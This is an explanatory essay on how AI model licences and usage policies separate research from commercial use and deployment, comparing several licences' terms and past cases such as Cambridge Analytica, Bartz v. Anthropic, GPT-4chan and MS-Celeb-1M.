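# Where research ends and deployment begins in AI licences and usage policies

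## What is a research-use clause, and what is it meant to protect?

A research-use clause is a term in a licence, company policy or law that allows an activity, or exempts it from a rule, because the activity is research. Such terms are common in artificial intelligence. Some companies publish models that outsiders may study but may not build a business on. Others ban dangerous uses of their models but make exceptions for scientists. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology, also has an exemption for scientific research. Because these clauses give researchers permissions that others lack, they give people a reason to call their work research. The main difficulty is drawing a boundary that does not depend on what users call their work.

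### How people get a model, and which document governs it

A trained model consists chiefly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. People get access to a model in two main ways. They can download the weights and run them on their own machines, as with Meta's Llama or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or they can send requests to a hosted service that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, as with Anthropic's Claude. There are also levels of access in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, separates services that offer only a chat window from those that let customers connect their own software or retrain the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*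 (2026) adds a further option, access for researchers only.

Developers have much more control over a model they host than over one whose weights they release. They can see the requests sent to a hosted model and close a user's account. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall every copy, and a business can run the model entirely inside its own systems. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists running the model in-house as one of the attractions.

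A licence governs downloaded weights. It gives the developer's permission to copy, run and alter the model on stated conditions. A usage policy governs a hosted service, where users receive no copy of the model. It sets the company's rules for using the model on its servers. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains that developers make such rules binding by writing them into their terms of service. Some developers also attach a list of banned uses to a licence. The data company Databricks offers other firms' models to its customers. Its *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists a usage policy but no licence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a licence plus a list of banned uses for Llama 3.3.

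Many downloadable models come with a licence but no list of banned uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers post weights, as of January 2026. It found a stated licence for 425 of them and a list of banned uses for only 106. About 61% had permissive licences of the kind used for open-source software, so research-only terms apply to a minority of the most popular models.

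A research-use clause in a licence usually permits use only for research, while one in a usage policy usually allows exceptions to the policy's restrictions for research. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), for example, bans malware, fraud and impersonation, among other things, but allows the company to grant exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations".

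Revenue explains much of the difference. A company that charges for each request to a hosted service earns money from commercial users, so it has no reason to exclude them. A developer that gives weights away collects no such fees. *Don't Be Lazy* (Hummel and Talcott, 2023) compared the terms then in force and found that OpenAI let customers use the output of its GPT models for any purpose, including sale, while Meta limited its downloadable LLaMA model to non-commercial use. Google's terms for its Bard chatbot instead barred users from developing machine-learning models with it.

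### Research, commerce and deployment

US federal rules on experiments with people define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (Code of Federal Regulations, *45 CFR 46.102 Definitions*). The knowledge must be intended to apply beyond the case studied, as when a psychologist tests why one kind of slogan works, rather than when a shop tests which of two slogans sells more of its soap.

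Commercial use has no settled definition. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used family of copyright licences, treats a use as non-commercial when it is "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Its *NonCommercial interpretation* explains that the definition says "primarily" because no activity is wholly cut off from commerce. NVIDIA, the chip maker, used a much narrower definition in a 2023 model licence, where "non-commercially" meant for research or evaluation only. *NVIDIA Prismer License* (2023), a lawyer's commentary, notes that this excludes teaching, charity and private entertainment, which most people would call non-commercial.

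Deployment means using a model for its practical function, so that people outside the study rely on it or feel its effects. It need not involve the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a developer's internal use of a system as deployment. It separates deployment from release, which means making the underlying model available to others, so a laboratory can release weights that nobody ever deploys.

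These three ideas can overlap. Suppose a software company runs a speech model on ten thousand old, anonymous phone calls to measure how often it mishears regional accents, then publishes the error rates. Nobody acts on the transcripts. A university installs the same model in its student counselling service, where it writes up calls and staff use the write-ups to decide whom to see first. The company has done research, while the university has deployed the model, even though it charges nobody.

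Research by companies, as in the example, is common. Business accounts for 73% of spending on research and development across the mostly rich countries of the OECD (OECD, 2026). The same activity can also be both research and deployment, as when the university tracks and publishes the model's errors while the counselling service runs. Under the federal rules on human subjects, some service programmes may include research. A boundary that assumes every project is one or the other will misclassify projects that are both. There are many of these in AI, because watching a model in real use is one of the better ways to learn about it.

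### Two interests that come apart

Developers have given two quite different reasons for research-only terms.

A research-use clause is meant partly to protect the developer's market. Mistral AI, a French company that had published its early models for anyone to use, introduced a restrictive licence in May 2024. Mistral AI (2024) explained that partners were building "high-margin products" with its models, which sometimes did nothing for Mistral's own success. Research and non-commercial work stayed free, but businesses had to contact the company. Creative Commons describes the same arrangement as a common use of its non-commercial licences, since the owner can still sell the commercial rights separately.

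Sometimes the market interest belongs to someone whose work the developer built on. NVIDIA's text-search model NV-Embed-v2 has a non-commercial licence, and *The Commercial Tax* (2026) traces the restriction to the training data, which included a Microsoft collection intended for "noncommercial research purposes only". An NVIDIA representative publicly gave the same explanation. NVIDIA points business users to a separate paid service.

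The other reason is to protect people the model may affect. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) says the company chose a non-commercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". A more recent case is Microsoft's VibeVoice, a speech model that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between several voices. The notes published with *VibeVoice* (2025) reserve the model for research and development and warn that people could use it for impersonation and fraud. Eleven days after releasing the model, Microsoft withdrew the code because it had found people using the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". By then an outsider had saved the code and the models, and reposted them, according to a notice on PyPI (2025), a public library of software packages.

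Limiting use to research seems a convenient way to address both concerns. A study on an isolated computer takes no customers from the developer and affects no bystanders, and it may add to public knowledge. As evidence of the benefits, *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights. A developer who cares about either interest can therefore allow research with little risk to it. Borderline cases are harder, because a limit drawn to protect one interest may not protect the other at all.

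A plain non-commercial licence restricts commercial use but not harmful use. If a speech model has such a licence, a bakery may not use it to read out opening hours on the telephone. The licence doesn't prohibit a man from cloning his former partner's voice to torment her, because he makes no money from it, though he may be committing a crime. Klyman found in 2024 that developers often released non-commercial models under licences with no restrictions on harmful use, in some cases deliberately, because such restrictions might deter researchers from attacking a model to find its faults.

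Narrowing the permission from "non-commercial" to "research" excludes the man but doesn't solve the problem. The bakery still can't use the model, but the permission arguably still covers an academic who tunes it to fool banks' voice checks and then posts the result for anyone to download.

Likewise, a restriction designed for safety doesn't protect the developer's market. If Mistral had banned only harmful uses, its partners could have kept selling their harmless and profitable products, which is what Mistral wanted to stop. Even a non-commercial term protects the market imperfectly, since, as Creative Commons warns, non-commercial uses can also affect the commercial market for a work. For example, a free service run by volunteers can take away paying customers.

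Some licence designers already separate the choice between research-only and open use from the choice of clauses against harmful behaviour. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) includes a case study of an online AI licence generator in which developers make these choices independently. Many research-use clauses don't separate them, so a reader has to work out from the surrounding text which interest the restriction to research is meant to protect.

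### Five ways to draw the line

Lawyers and developers have tried several kinds of fact as the place to put the boundary. They reduce to five tests.

- A status test draws the line by who is acting. Meta took applications for LLaMA case by case from people in universities, government, civil society and industrial research laboratories.
- A purpose test draws it by why the work is done. The AI Act exempts systems and models that someone develops for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, a phrase whose limits *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines.
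- An activity test draws it by what people actually do. In its current research licence, Mistral AI rules out use by company employees in their daily tasks.
- An outcome test draws it by where the model, its outputs or the results end up. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that a scientist who posts a model alongside a paper may lose the Act's exemption by doing so, though the experiment was the same before and after.
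- A hazard test draws it by the harm the work could foreseeably cause, whatever its purpose. A rule against using a model to make a virus more contagious would apply to a vaccine researcher and a terrorist alike.

Few clauses rely on a single test. Mistral AI also requires a research purpose and bars any distribution by a commercial entity, even free of charge, so its definition combines purpose, activity and status. Google's policy starts with hazard but lets purpose override it. Creative Commons expressly rejects a status test, so a company may use a non-commercial work if the use itself is non-commercial, and a university's use does not qualify automatically.

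### What would make a line principled

A boundary between research and everything else is principled if it has three properties.

The limits of a research exemption have to follow from the reason for it. If the concern is the developer's market, the limits should depend on lost sales or competing products, and if the concern is safety, they should depend on who could be harmed. Exempting anyone with a university email address suits neither purpose, because universities also deploy models and sell services, and much harmless research happens in companies.

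An outsider, such as a judge, a regulator or the developer's own staff, also has to be able to use contracts, records, invoices or computer logs to check whether a use qualifies as research, without relying on the user's account of their intentions. The phrase "for research purposes" alone doesn't make such a check possible.

Finally, relabelling a project must not change which side of the line it falls on. A rule can be easy to check and still fail this requirement. If a rule exempts any project with a written research plan on file, an outsider can check for the plan in a minute, but a company can get the exemption in an afternoon by writing a plan for the product it was going to launch anyway. The rule prevents this only if the plan has to change what the company does, for instance by capping the number of people the model serves or setting a date on which the trial stops.

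How easily a company can verify that users stay within a line depends partly on how they access the model. A limit such as a thousand requests a day is easy to verify on a hosted service, where the company already counts requests. If the same limit appears in the licence for downloaded weights, the company has to rely on the user's word unless a lawsuit or a whistleblower reveals a breach. Chae and colleagues observe that developers of such models often have no practical way to detect what people do with their copies. Klyman replies that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even when nobody enforces it. That is probably right, and it is a reason to write the rule clearly, but a safety clause is meant to restrain the bad actors who remain.

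## What do AI licences count as research?

Companies' definitions of permitted research vary widely in length. NVIDIA limited its Prismer model to "research or evaluation purposes only", a phrase that also appears in an earlier licence from Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. The phrase restricts only the purpose of use, without defining research or limiting how long an evaluation may last or who may take part.

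Mistral AI's research licence is much stricter. Use must be "solely" for personal, scientific or academic research, and it must be non-profit and non-commercial, with no direct or indirect connection to commercial activities or business operations. The licence's examples of work that doesn't qualify include employees' daily tasks, distribution by companies, and any test or proof of concept "intended to generate revenue". These examples make the definition easier to apply, because a judge can more easily establish who employs someone than why that person ran a test.

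Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX image generators, is stricter than NVIDIA and looser than Mistral. Its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* lets individuals use its models for research, study and hobbies, and lets charities use them for charitable purposes. Companies may test and evaluate them and do non-commercial research "in a non-production environment", meaning away from the systems that run the business. All these uses are allowed only if the user receives no direct or indirect payment from them. The licence also rules out any use that involves direct interaction with end users or "has impact on" them, which comes close to banning deployment itself, whether or not anyone pays.

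Google DeepMind first considers who the user works for. AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, is available to universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies, according to the terms quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Their staff may not use it on behalf of a company, because the ban on commercial activities includes "research on behalf of commercial organizations", according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form. A university therefore may not use the model in an experiment commissioned by a company, even if it could use it in the same experiment for its own research.

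Google DeepMind checks applicants' affiliation before giving them the AlphaFold 3 weights. HKU's *AlphaFold 3*, a guide for users at the University of Hong Kong, tells applicants to supply a university email address and a link to the university's public website. Google DeepMind then decides at its discretion whether to approve the application. An email address is good evidence of where someone works, but it does little to show whom a particular study is for.

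MiniMax (2026), a Chinese developer, published its M2.7 language model under a non-commercial licence that covers more than research. Individuals may run the model on their own machines for coding and building applications. Non-profit organisations, academic institutions and researchers get express permission for non-commercial research and education. Permission depends on whether a use is "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", which is nearly the wording that Creative Commons uses. EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement*, which covers models for designing proteins, is somewhat less vague because it also excludes uses that help to develop a product or service for sale.

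Some companies seem to choose which models carry these terms based on commercial value. Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026) lists two closely related FLUX models. Anyone may use the smaller model for any purpose, but a business needs a separate licence for the larger one. The models do the same job, so it is hard to see a safety reason for the difference.

Research-only terms may also be becoming less common. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a model with downloadable weights under a new "FLUX Kommunity License", although the company still sells separate commercial licences for it. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Alibaba released one recent Qwen model under an ordinary open-source licence and a larger one under terms that restrict certain businesses above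 a revenue threshold.

### Fine-tuned versions and outputs

Most licences that limit a model to research also limit modified versions of it. Otherwise, users could easily escape the limit by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. This produces a different set of weights, often at low cost. Mistral applies its research limit to every modified version, whoever made it. Black Forest Labs and MiniMax also restrict modified versions, and NVIDIA extends its limit to "derivative works".

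NVIDIA's Prismer licence lets the company and its affiliates use the model "and any derivative works" commercially. The lawyer's commentary in *NVIDIA Prismer License* points out that this could include versions made by other people, though the lawyer isn't certain that NVIDIA meant this. If it does, NVIDIA could sell a university's improved version of Prismer, while the university could use it only non-commercially.

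The licences differ much more on outputs, meaning the text, images or predictions that a model produces. Mistral claims no ownership of outputs but limits their use to research. Google DeepMind bars people from using AlphaFold 3's predictions commercially or to train a similar model. MiniMax's licence has no separate rule on outputs. Someone who generates text to sell is using the model commercially, but the licence doesn't address a person who comes across the text later.

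Black Forest Labs' FLUX licence contradicts itself on commercial use of outputs. One clause allows the use of outputs for any purpose, "including for commercial purposes", except training a model that competes with FLUX, subject to the prohibitions elsewhere in the licence. A later clause prohibits commercial use of the model "or any data produced by the FLUX Model", which surely includes the images it makes. Read literally, that prohibition cancels most of the permission.

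Users had already worried about this. Black Forest Labs had told them on its *FLUX.1 dev* page that they could use images commercially. When a revised licence came out, someone opened a discussion titled *Licence v-1.1 removes “commercial outputs” line* to ask whether freelancers could still use FLUX images in paid work. The later version expressly allowed this again, so the company probably does mean to permit it. A freelancer with a cautious client would still want written confirmation.

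| Licence | Tests it uses | May a company evaluate the model? | Limits on outputs | Limits on fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, research licence | Purpose, activity, status, outcome | No | Research only | Research only |
| *NVIDIA Prismer License* | Purpose | Yes | The research clause doesn't mention them | Research or evaluation only, except for NVIDIA |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX v2.1 | Activity, purpose, status, hazard | Yes, outside production | Clauses conflict on commercial use; no training of competing models | Same as the original |
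| Google DeepMind, AlphaFold 3 | Status, purpose, outcome | No | Non-commercial only; no training of similar models | Sharing of the weights outside the user's organisation barred |
| MiniMax, M2.7 | Purpose, status, hazard | Not stated | None stated | Same as the original |

The licences differ further when a project is neither typical scientific research nor typical business. The six hypothetical cases below assume that each licence's terms apply to a model suited to the job, since FLUX generates images and AlphaFold 3 predicts molecular structures.

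### A doctoral student with a company grant

NVIDIA's wording clearly allows a doctoral student funded by a drug company to use the model in a published study, because the work is research and the source of the money is irrelevant. MiniMax's wording probably allows it too, unless the study is mainly a way for somebody to make money.

Mistral's licence is harder to apply. The study is academic research, but the company paying for it presumably hopes to benefit, and the licence excludes even an indirect connection with commercial activities. A strict reading would disqualify a great deal of university science. Under a lenient reading, the grant would disqualify the study only if the company controlled the work or got something in return. Nothing in the licence settles which reading is correct.

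For AlphaFold 3, the issue is whether a company-funded student acts "on behalf of" the company. A donation towards whatever the student wants to study looks safe, but a contract that lets the company pick the molecules and see the results first does not look safe. Many arrangements fall between these, such as one where the student chooses the topic and the company has the first option to license any invention.

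Black Forest Labs' licence gives a company's engineers clearer permission than it gives a doctoral student funded by a grant. It names individuals, companies and charities but not universities, though some would qualify as charities. The permission for individuals covers research "for the benefit of public knowledge", but the same clause refers to uses unconnected with "employment responsibilities", and many doctoral students are employees. The grant might also count as an indirect payment arising from use of the model. PolyForm, a set of standard licences written by lawyers for software companies, describes personal research in almost the same words. It avoids the problem because it also lets charities, universities and public health bodies use the software, whatever their source of funding.

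A licence can settle in one sentence whether commercially funded research counts as noncommercial use. In Law Insider, an online library of contract language, one clause in the *Noncommercial Use definition* excludes research that a commercial entity funds, while a clause in the *noncommercial use license* provides that research funded by a commercial organisation is not commercial use. The AI licences could have adopted either rule, but as they stand, a student with commercial funding has to guess.

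### An engineer's trial week

An engineer at a software company might run a model for a week so that her employer can decide whether to buy a licence. NVIDIA and Alibaba explicitly allow this ordinary kind of evaluation. Black Forest Labs also allows it, provided she doesn't use the model in production systems.

Mistral's licence doesn't count an engineer's test of a model for her employer as research, because testing software is part of her daily work and deciding what to buy is a business operation. The company would need Mistral's permission before finding out whether the model is worth paying for. AlphaFold 3's terms exclude her simply because her employer is commercial. EvolutionaryScale's wording would probably exclude her too if the company were choosing a component for something it planned to sell.

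MiniMax's licence for M2.7 plainly allows an engineer to download the model at home and build an application for herself. It is less clear whether she can do the same to try out the model for her employer, because the list of permitted free uses doesn't mention companies. The answer depends on whether a trial that may lead to a purchase is "primarily intended for commercial advantage". Her employer's lawyers would probably say that it is, and write to MiniMax for authorisation.

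Licences that allow evaluation seldom limit how long it may last. Neither NVIDIA's definition nor the FLUX licence sets an end date. Suppose the engineer's week becomes six months, and colleagues in marketing start using pictures from the test machine in the company's adverts. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025) listed a commercial licence at $999 a month in September 2025, so the engineer's company has a financial reason to go on testing. The adverts don't count as testing, even if the company calls the machine a test environment. But because the clauses on outputs conflict, the marketing department could quote one of them in its defence.

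### A free pilot for 200 customers

The shortest definitions of research work worst in cases like that of a start-up that gives 200 customers free access to a service built on the model and calls it a study. The start-up can argue that it is evaluating the model by watching people use it, and nothing in NVIDIA's phrase "research or evaluation purposes only" excludes customers from an evaluation. NVIDIA could answer that the start-up is also trying to win customers, so evaluation isn't its only purpose, but NVIDIA would then need evidence of what the start-up intended.

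MiniMax would face a similar dispute. Its leading example of commercial use is a product or service offered "for a fee", and the pilot is free. The start-up presumably hopes some of the 200 will eventually pay, which points to commercial advantage, but the founders would no doubt say they mainly wanted to learn.

Other licences avoid this argument because they make the start-up's intentions and research plan irrelevant. Black Forest Labs excludes direct interaction with end users, and 200 customers are end users. Mistral excludes any provision of the model by a commercial entity through a hosted service, paid or free. EvolutionaryScale's definition excludes "the provision of Outputs as a service". In each case an outsider needs to know only that a company offered the service and customers used it.

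Even a clear rule can be enforced only if somebody notices the breach. Black Forest Labs warns in its *FLUX.2 dev* model card that it may approach "known deployers" at random to check that they use the required content filters, but it is unlikely to know about a start-up running an unannounced pilot on its own servers.

None of these licences sets a number of participants above which a study becomes a service. Even if the start-up had invited eight volunteers to its office for an afternoon, the FLUX wording would still exclude the study, because the volunteers would interact directly with the model. A rule broad enough to stop product launches disguised as research can also stop ordinary experiments on how people use AI, which a company may need to run to tell whether a model is safe to deploy.

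### A hospital that treats patients and collects data

If a non-profit hospital uses an AI model every day to sort referrals by urgency and records the decisions for a paper, the project is both research and deployment.

The words "solely" in Mistral's licence and "only" in NVIDIA's exclude the hospital's use, because sorting referrals is medical care that the hospital would need to do even if nobody were writing a paper. Black Forest Labs permits charities to use its models for charitable purposes, but its ban on uses that affect end users overrides that permission. The same licence also warns that anyone who uses the model in a way that could cause serious injury does so at their own risk. This warning shifts liability to the hospital without permitting the use.

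The hospital has a better case under terms that depend mainly on the user's status. It is the sort of non-commercial organisation that AlphaFold 3's terms favour, and PolyForm would allow its use solely because of the type of organisation it is. Google DeepMind evidently saw the risk that such a user would apply a model to patient care when it released a later model, AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* prohibit use "for clinical purposes", so a university hospital that qualifies as a user still may not treat patients with the model's help.

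Under MiniMax's licence, the answer would depend on whether the hospital charges for care, because the licence counts any paid service to third parties that relies on the model as commercial. A hospital that charges patients or their insurers seems to fall under this even if it makes no profit. A government-funded hospital that treats everyone free could argue that it has no commercial aim. Patients in both hospitals face the same danger if the model puts a heart attack at the bottom of the list.

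The hospital could get most of its data without this problem if staff sorted the referrals as usual, ran the model on the same referrals afterwards, and compared the results. Nobody would wait longer because of the model's mistakes. Mistral's and NVIDIA's licences would probably both allow this, provided the hospital had no commercial interest in the result.

### A product trained on a university's published outputs

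A university runs the model and publishes a large set of its outputs with a paper, without breaking any rule. A firm then downloads the outputs and trains a commercial product on them. Training one model on another's outputs, often called distillation, can transfer much of what the first model does without copying its weights.

If the university had given the firm a fine-tuned copy of the model, the limits would clearly apply to the firm, because they carry over with the weights. Outputs are less clear because the firm never uses the model itself. NVIDIA's research clause doesn't mention outputs, and MiniMax's licence has no rule for them once they are passed to someone else.

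Mistral's licence goes further by limiting outputs to research, but this limit may not bind the firm, because it was the university that accepted the agreement. Users who pass on the model must include a copy of the licence, but users who pass on outputs need not, so the firm may not even know that the terms exist. Mistral could still argue that the firm accepted the licence without reading it. People also accept the licence by using a "Derivative", which includes any "work based on the Mistral Model", and the argument would hold if a product trained on Mistral's outputs is such a work. Black Forest Labs rules out part of that argument for its own models by stating that outputs are not derivatives.

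The FLUX licence puts the responsibility on the university instead. It forbids a licensee to "permit, assist or cause" others to do what the licence prohibits, which, read literally, includes commercial use of data the model produced. So the university might be in breach for publishing images with no conditions attached, while the firm, which agreed to no terms, might not be.

Google DeepMind has the most developed answer. Users of AlphaFold 3 may publish its predictions, but they must give clear notice of the terms and may not allow others to use the predictions commercially or to train a similar model. A firm that downloads a properly labelled dataset has therefore been warned, but only a court can decide whether the warning binds a firm that never agreed to the terms.

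### A tester with no employer

Someone not affiliated with a university or company downloads the model and tests whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent. He works in his spare time and intends to report what he finds.

Several of the licences allow research by someone with no affiliation. Mistral's covers "personal" research, although a cash reward for the findings might undermine the researcher's claim to a non-profit purpose. MiniMax's allows personal experimentation, and NVIDIA's definition doesn't mention the researcher's status. But an unaffiliated researcher can't get access to AlphaFold 3, because they can't name a non-commercial organisation on the form. That exclusion would apply whatever their expertise or intentions.

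Black Forest Labs' FLUX licence lets a tester use the model for personal research but forbids some of the methods testers need. It bars users from circumventing the model's protections or enabling functions that the company has disabled. Testers do this routinely, because they can't learn much about how well a safeguard works without attacking it. In its model card for FLUX.2 dev, the company gives support for outside research as the aim of the non-commercial release, so the ban is probably directed at people who want to make illegal images, but as written it also applies to testers.

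The FLUX licence also has the clearest example of a hazard test. It prohibits surveillance, "including any research or development relating to surveillance", so a scholarly purpose does not exempt the work. MiniMax likewise prohibits any military purpose, with no exception for study. Neither rule covers a civilian studying what a language model can reveal about chemistry, and he can meet most of the definitions by calling his project research, whether he is careful or reckless.

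If the tester succeeds, he will have working instructions on his laptop. Mistral lets him share them for research purposes. MiniMax forbids him to spread content that the law prohibits, and the instructions may or may not count as such content. None of the licences requires him to tell the developer first, keep the instructions off the internet or store them securely.

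## When has a research label covered commercial or harmful AI work?

Some AI projects labelled "research" were commercial, or plainly not studies, from the start. Researchers have also released work for genuine study that other people then used in ways the researchers had ruled out. And some real researchers have deceived or harmed people during their studies. Checking intentions at the outset would expose only the projects that were never research.

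### Projects that were never really research

In early 2014 the British firm SCL Elections approached Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer who ran a laboratory at the University of Cambridge. Other researchers at the university had found that people's Facebook likes can predict their personality, and SCL's affiliate Cambridge Analytica wanted to sell such predictions to American political campaigns. In May Kogan formed a company, Global Science Research, which agreed in June to collect Facebook profiles in 11 US states, give each person a personality score and match the scores to voter records.

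Kogan's laboratory already had a Facebook app, which was valuable because older apps kept their access to data on users' friends for longer. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop letting apps collect this data, but it gave existing apps another year. Phillips wrote in *Opinion of the Commission*, the 2019 decision of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that this extension made Kogan "an appealing partner". Kogan repurposed the app for the contract, which gave the consultancy access that a new commercial app could not have had. Facebook later said that the app had been presented as a research app used by psychologists.

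That summer a survey company recruited Americans to answer questions for a few dollars and let the app read their Facebook profiles. Half refused at first. The organisers then promised not to download names or other identifiable information, but the app collected each person's Facebook ID, which links to their profile. It gathered data on 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had never interacted with it. Facebook's own estimate was as high as 87 million, according to MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds*.

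The survey was a commercial job from the start, although the laboratory's app may have been used for real studies before 2014. Kogan signed the contract before the survey began, and Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid more than $500,000 in costs and wrote some of the questions.

After journalists exposed the project in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan and SCL certified that they had, but the FTC found that somebody still held the data or models built from it. The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, to delete both, and Kogan settled on similar terms. Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint, so the FTC accepted the alleged facts as true, uncontested. The FTC did not have to decide whether the project was research, because the false promise about identifiable data was enough to rule against the company.

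Kogan would have passed a status test based on his university post and failed one based on his company. An outcome test would have been harder for him to evade, because the contract stated who would receive the scores, but Facebook would have had to ask for the contract.

Anthropic's "research library" is a less clear-cut case. US copyright law lists research among the purposes that can make copying a fair use, which needs no permission. Three authors sued the company in 2024 in Bartz v. Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought and scanned millions of printed books, telling booksellers they were for its research library. The executive in charge of the purchases said the company would use the collection for research or to inform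 its products.

Anthropic's lawyers argued that the company needed the copies to train its models and that training transformed the books enough to make the copying fair use. They did not rest their case on the word "research", and at the hearing they conceded that the label alone would not justify copying: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want. Judge William Alsup used the remark against Anthropic, writing that it stated the basic problem with the pirated copies.

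Alsup looked at what Anthropic did with each copy, and considered its stated intentions only where they helped explain that use. He held that training models on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but building a library out of pirated copies was not. Anthropic could have paid for those books, and it kept some even after deciding never to train on them again. In July 2026 another judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement covering more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 a book (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026).

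The research label was partly accurate here, because Anthropic's engineers did compare different selections of books to see which made better models. But keeping a permanent stock of books for any use that may come up isn't a study, and Alsup in effect applied an activity test. An outcome test would have led to the opposite result, because the training he allowed fed a service that earned more than $1 billion a year, while some of the pirated books never contributed to any model.

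GPT-4chan was closer to a stunt. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned an open language model on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse. In 2022 he used bots running the model to post thousands of messages on the same board without telling its users. Some users noticed an unusually prolific poster whose messages seemed to come from the Seychelles, but Kilcher himself revealed the project in a video that June. He also put the model's weights on Hugging Face, with a description that suggested uses such as studying anonymous forums and detecting toxic speech.

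Hugging Face soon blocked downloads. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a statement condemning the bots, and hundreds of academics and engineers signed it. Kilcher called the posting a prank that did little harm, given what 4chan was already like. His view is at least arguable, but the site's users had no say in the posting.

The weights could have been useful for research, but the posting is much harder to defend because Kilcher set out no research question and had no ethics board to review the plan. Applying a purpose test to the whole project would have led to a long argument about the weights. An activity test separates running the model on a private computer, which harmed nobody, from letting it talk to strangers. A status test would also have stopped Kilcher, since he was acting on his own, but it would stop every careful researcher who works alone.

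### Research that other people put to other uses

In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of about 100,000 people that it had gathered from the web. Its licence allowed only "non-commercial research". The Financial Times reported in 2019 that users included IBM, Alibaba and the Chinese face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. The University of Washington had a similar experience with MegaFace, a research dataset that it built from photographs on the sharing site Flickr. It held pictures of nearly 700,000 people, children among them, and the New York Times found in 2019 that dozens of companies had downloaded it to train face-recognition systems. The people in the pictures had not agreed to any of this. (LAION, a German non-profit, later released image datasets that companies used to train commercial image generators.)

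*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines how research data gets into commercial use. The researchers listed 54 datasets for recognising faces or people and studied three closely. Labeled Faces in the Wild was the most cited of the 54, allowing for its age. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a collection of surveillance video from Duke University, were the most cited of those that their creators had withdrawn. They then searched for derivatives (altered versions of the data, and models trained on it) and for papers that cited the originals or the derivatives. They sampled 946 of these papers and recorded which ones had used the data.

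Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M down in April 2019, days after the second of two critical reports on it, and told a journalist it had done so "because the research challenge is over". Peng and colleagues sampled about a fifth of the relevant papers published the next year and found 54 uses of the dataset or its derivatives. They found 73 such uses of DukeMTMC, which its creators had also withdrawn in April 2019. Copies of Microsoft's photographs remained on a file-sharing network and the Internet Archive.

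A gap in the licence mattered more than these leftover copies. Anyone could train a face-recognition model on the photographs and publish it under different terms. Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only 3 kept the restriction to non-commercial research, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. A business that trained on the photographs itself would fairly clearly be breaking the licence, but one that downloaded any of those 18 models would get much the same benefit and might never see Microsoft's terms.

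Nobody knows how many businesses have used models trained on non-commercial data. Peng and colleagues looked for evidence in 14 online discussions where people asked whether they could use such models commercially. One reply said that everyone assumes data licences don't apply to the trained models, because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did. Peng and colleagues call this evidence tentative and anecdotal, and they found no clear commercial use of DukeMTMC. They also note that its ban on commercial use does not cover governments, which could use the videos for surveillance without selling anything.

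Microsoft's licence already had a purpose test. But it had no outcome test that extended to models trained on the data, and Microsoft had nobody to apply such a test. Applying one would not have been hard here, since the 18 licences were public. Checking a finished commercial product is much harder, because a company can choose not to disclose what it trained on.

People began using Microsoft's VibeVoice speech model outside research much faster, and Microsoft withdrew the code within a fortnight of releasing it in August 2025. The model's notes reserved it for research, but Microsoft had released it under the MIT License, a short open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the software. The notes reproduced in Microsoft's *VibeVoice 1.5B* describe the release as "not intended or licensed" for imitating a real person's voice without recorded consent, but the MIT License contains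 no such exclusion. A user accused of breaking the research limit could reasonably argue that the licence allowed it.

Microsoft gave no examples of what people had done in its withdrawal notice, though a copy of its documentation, Microsoft's *VibeVoice TTS*, gives "widespread misuse" as the reason for disabling installation. According to text preserved on PyPI, Microsoft first said it would keep the project closed until it was confident that out-of-scope use was "no longer possible". No company could honestly have said that once outsiders had copies. The current notice drops this condition and says only that Microsoft has removed the speech code, but the same page still links to the weights of the smaller speech model. Microsoft has since released a different speech model with supplied voices, and a transcription model, which cannot clone voices.

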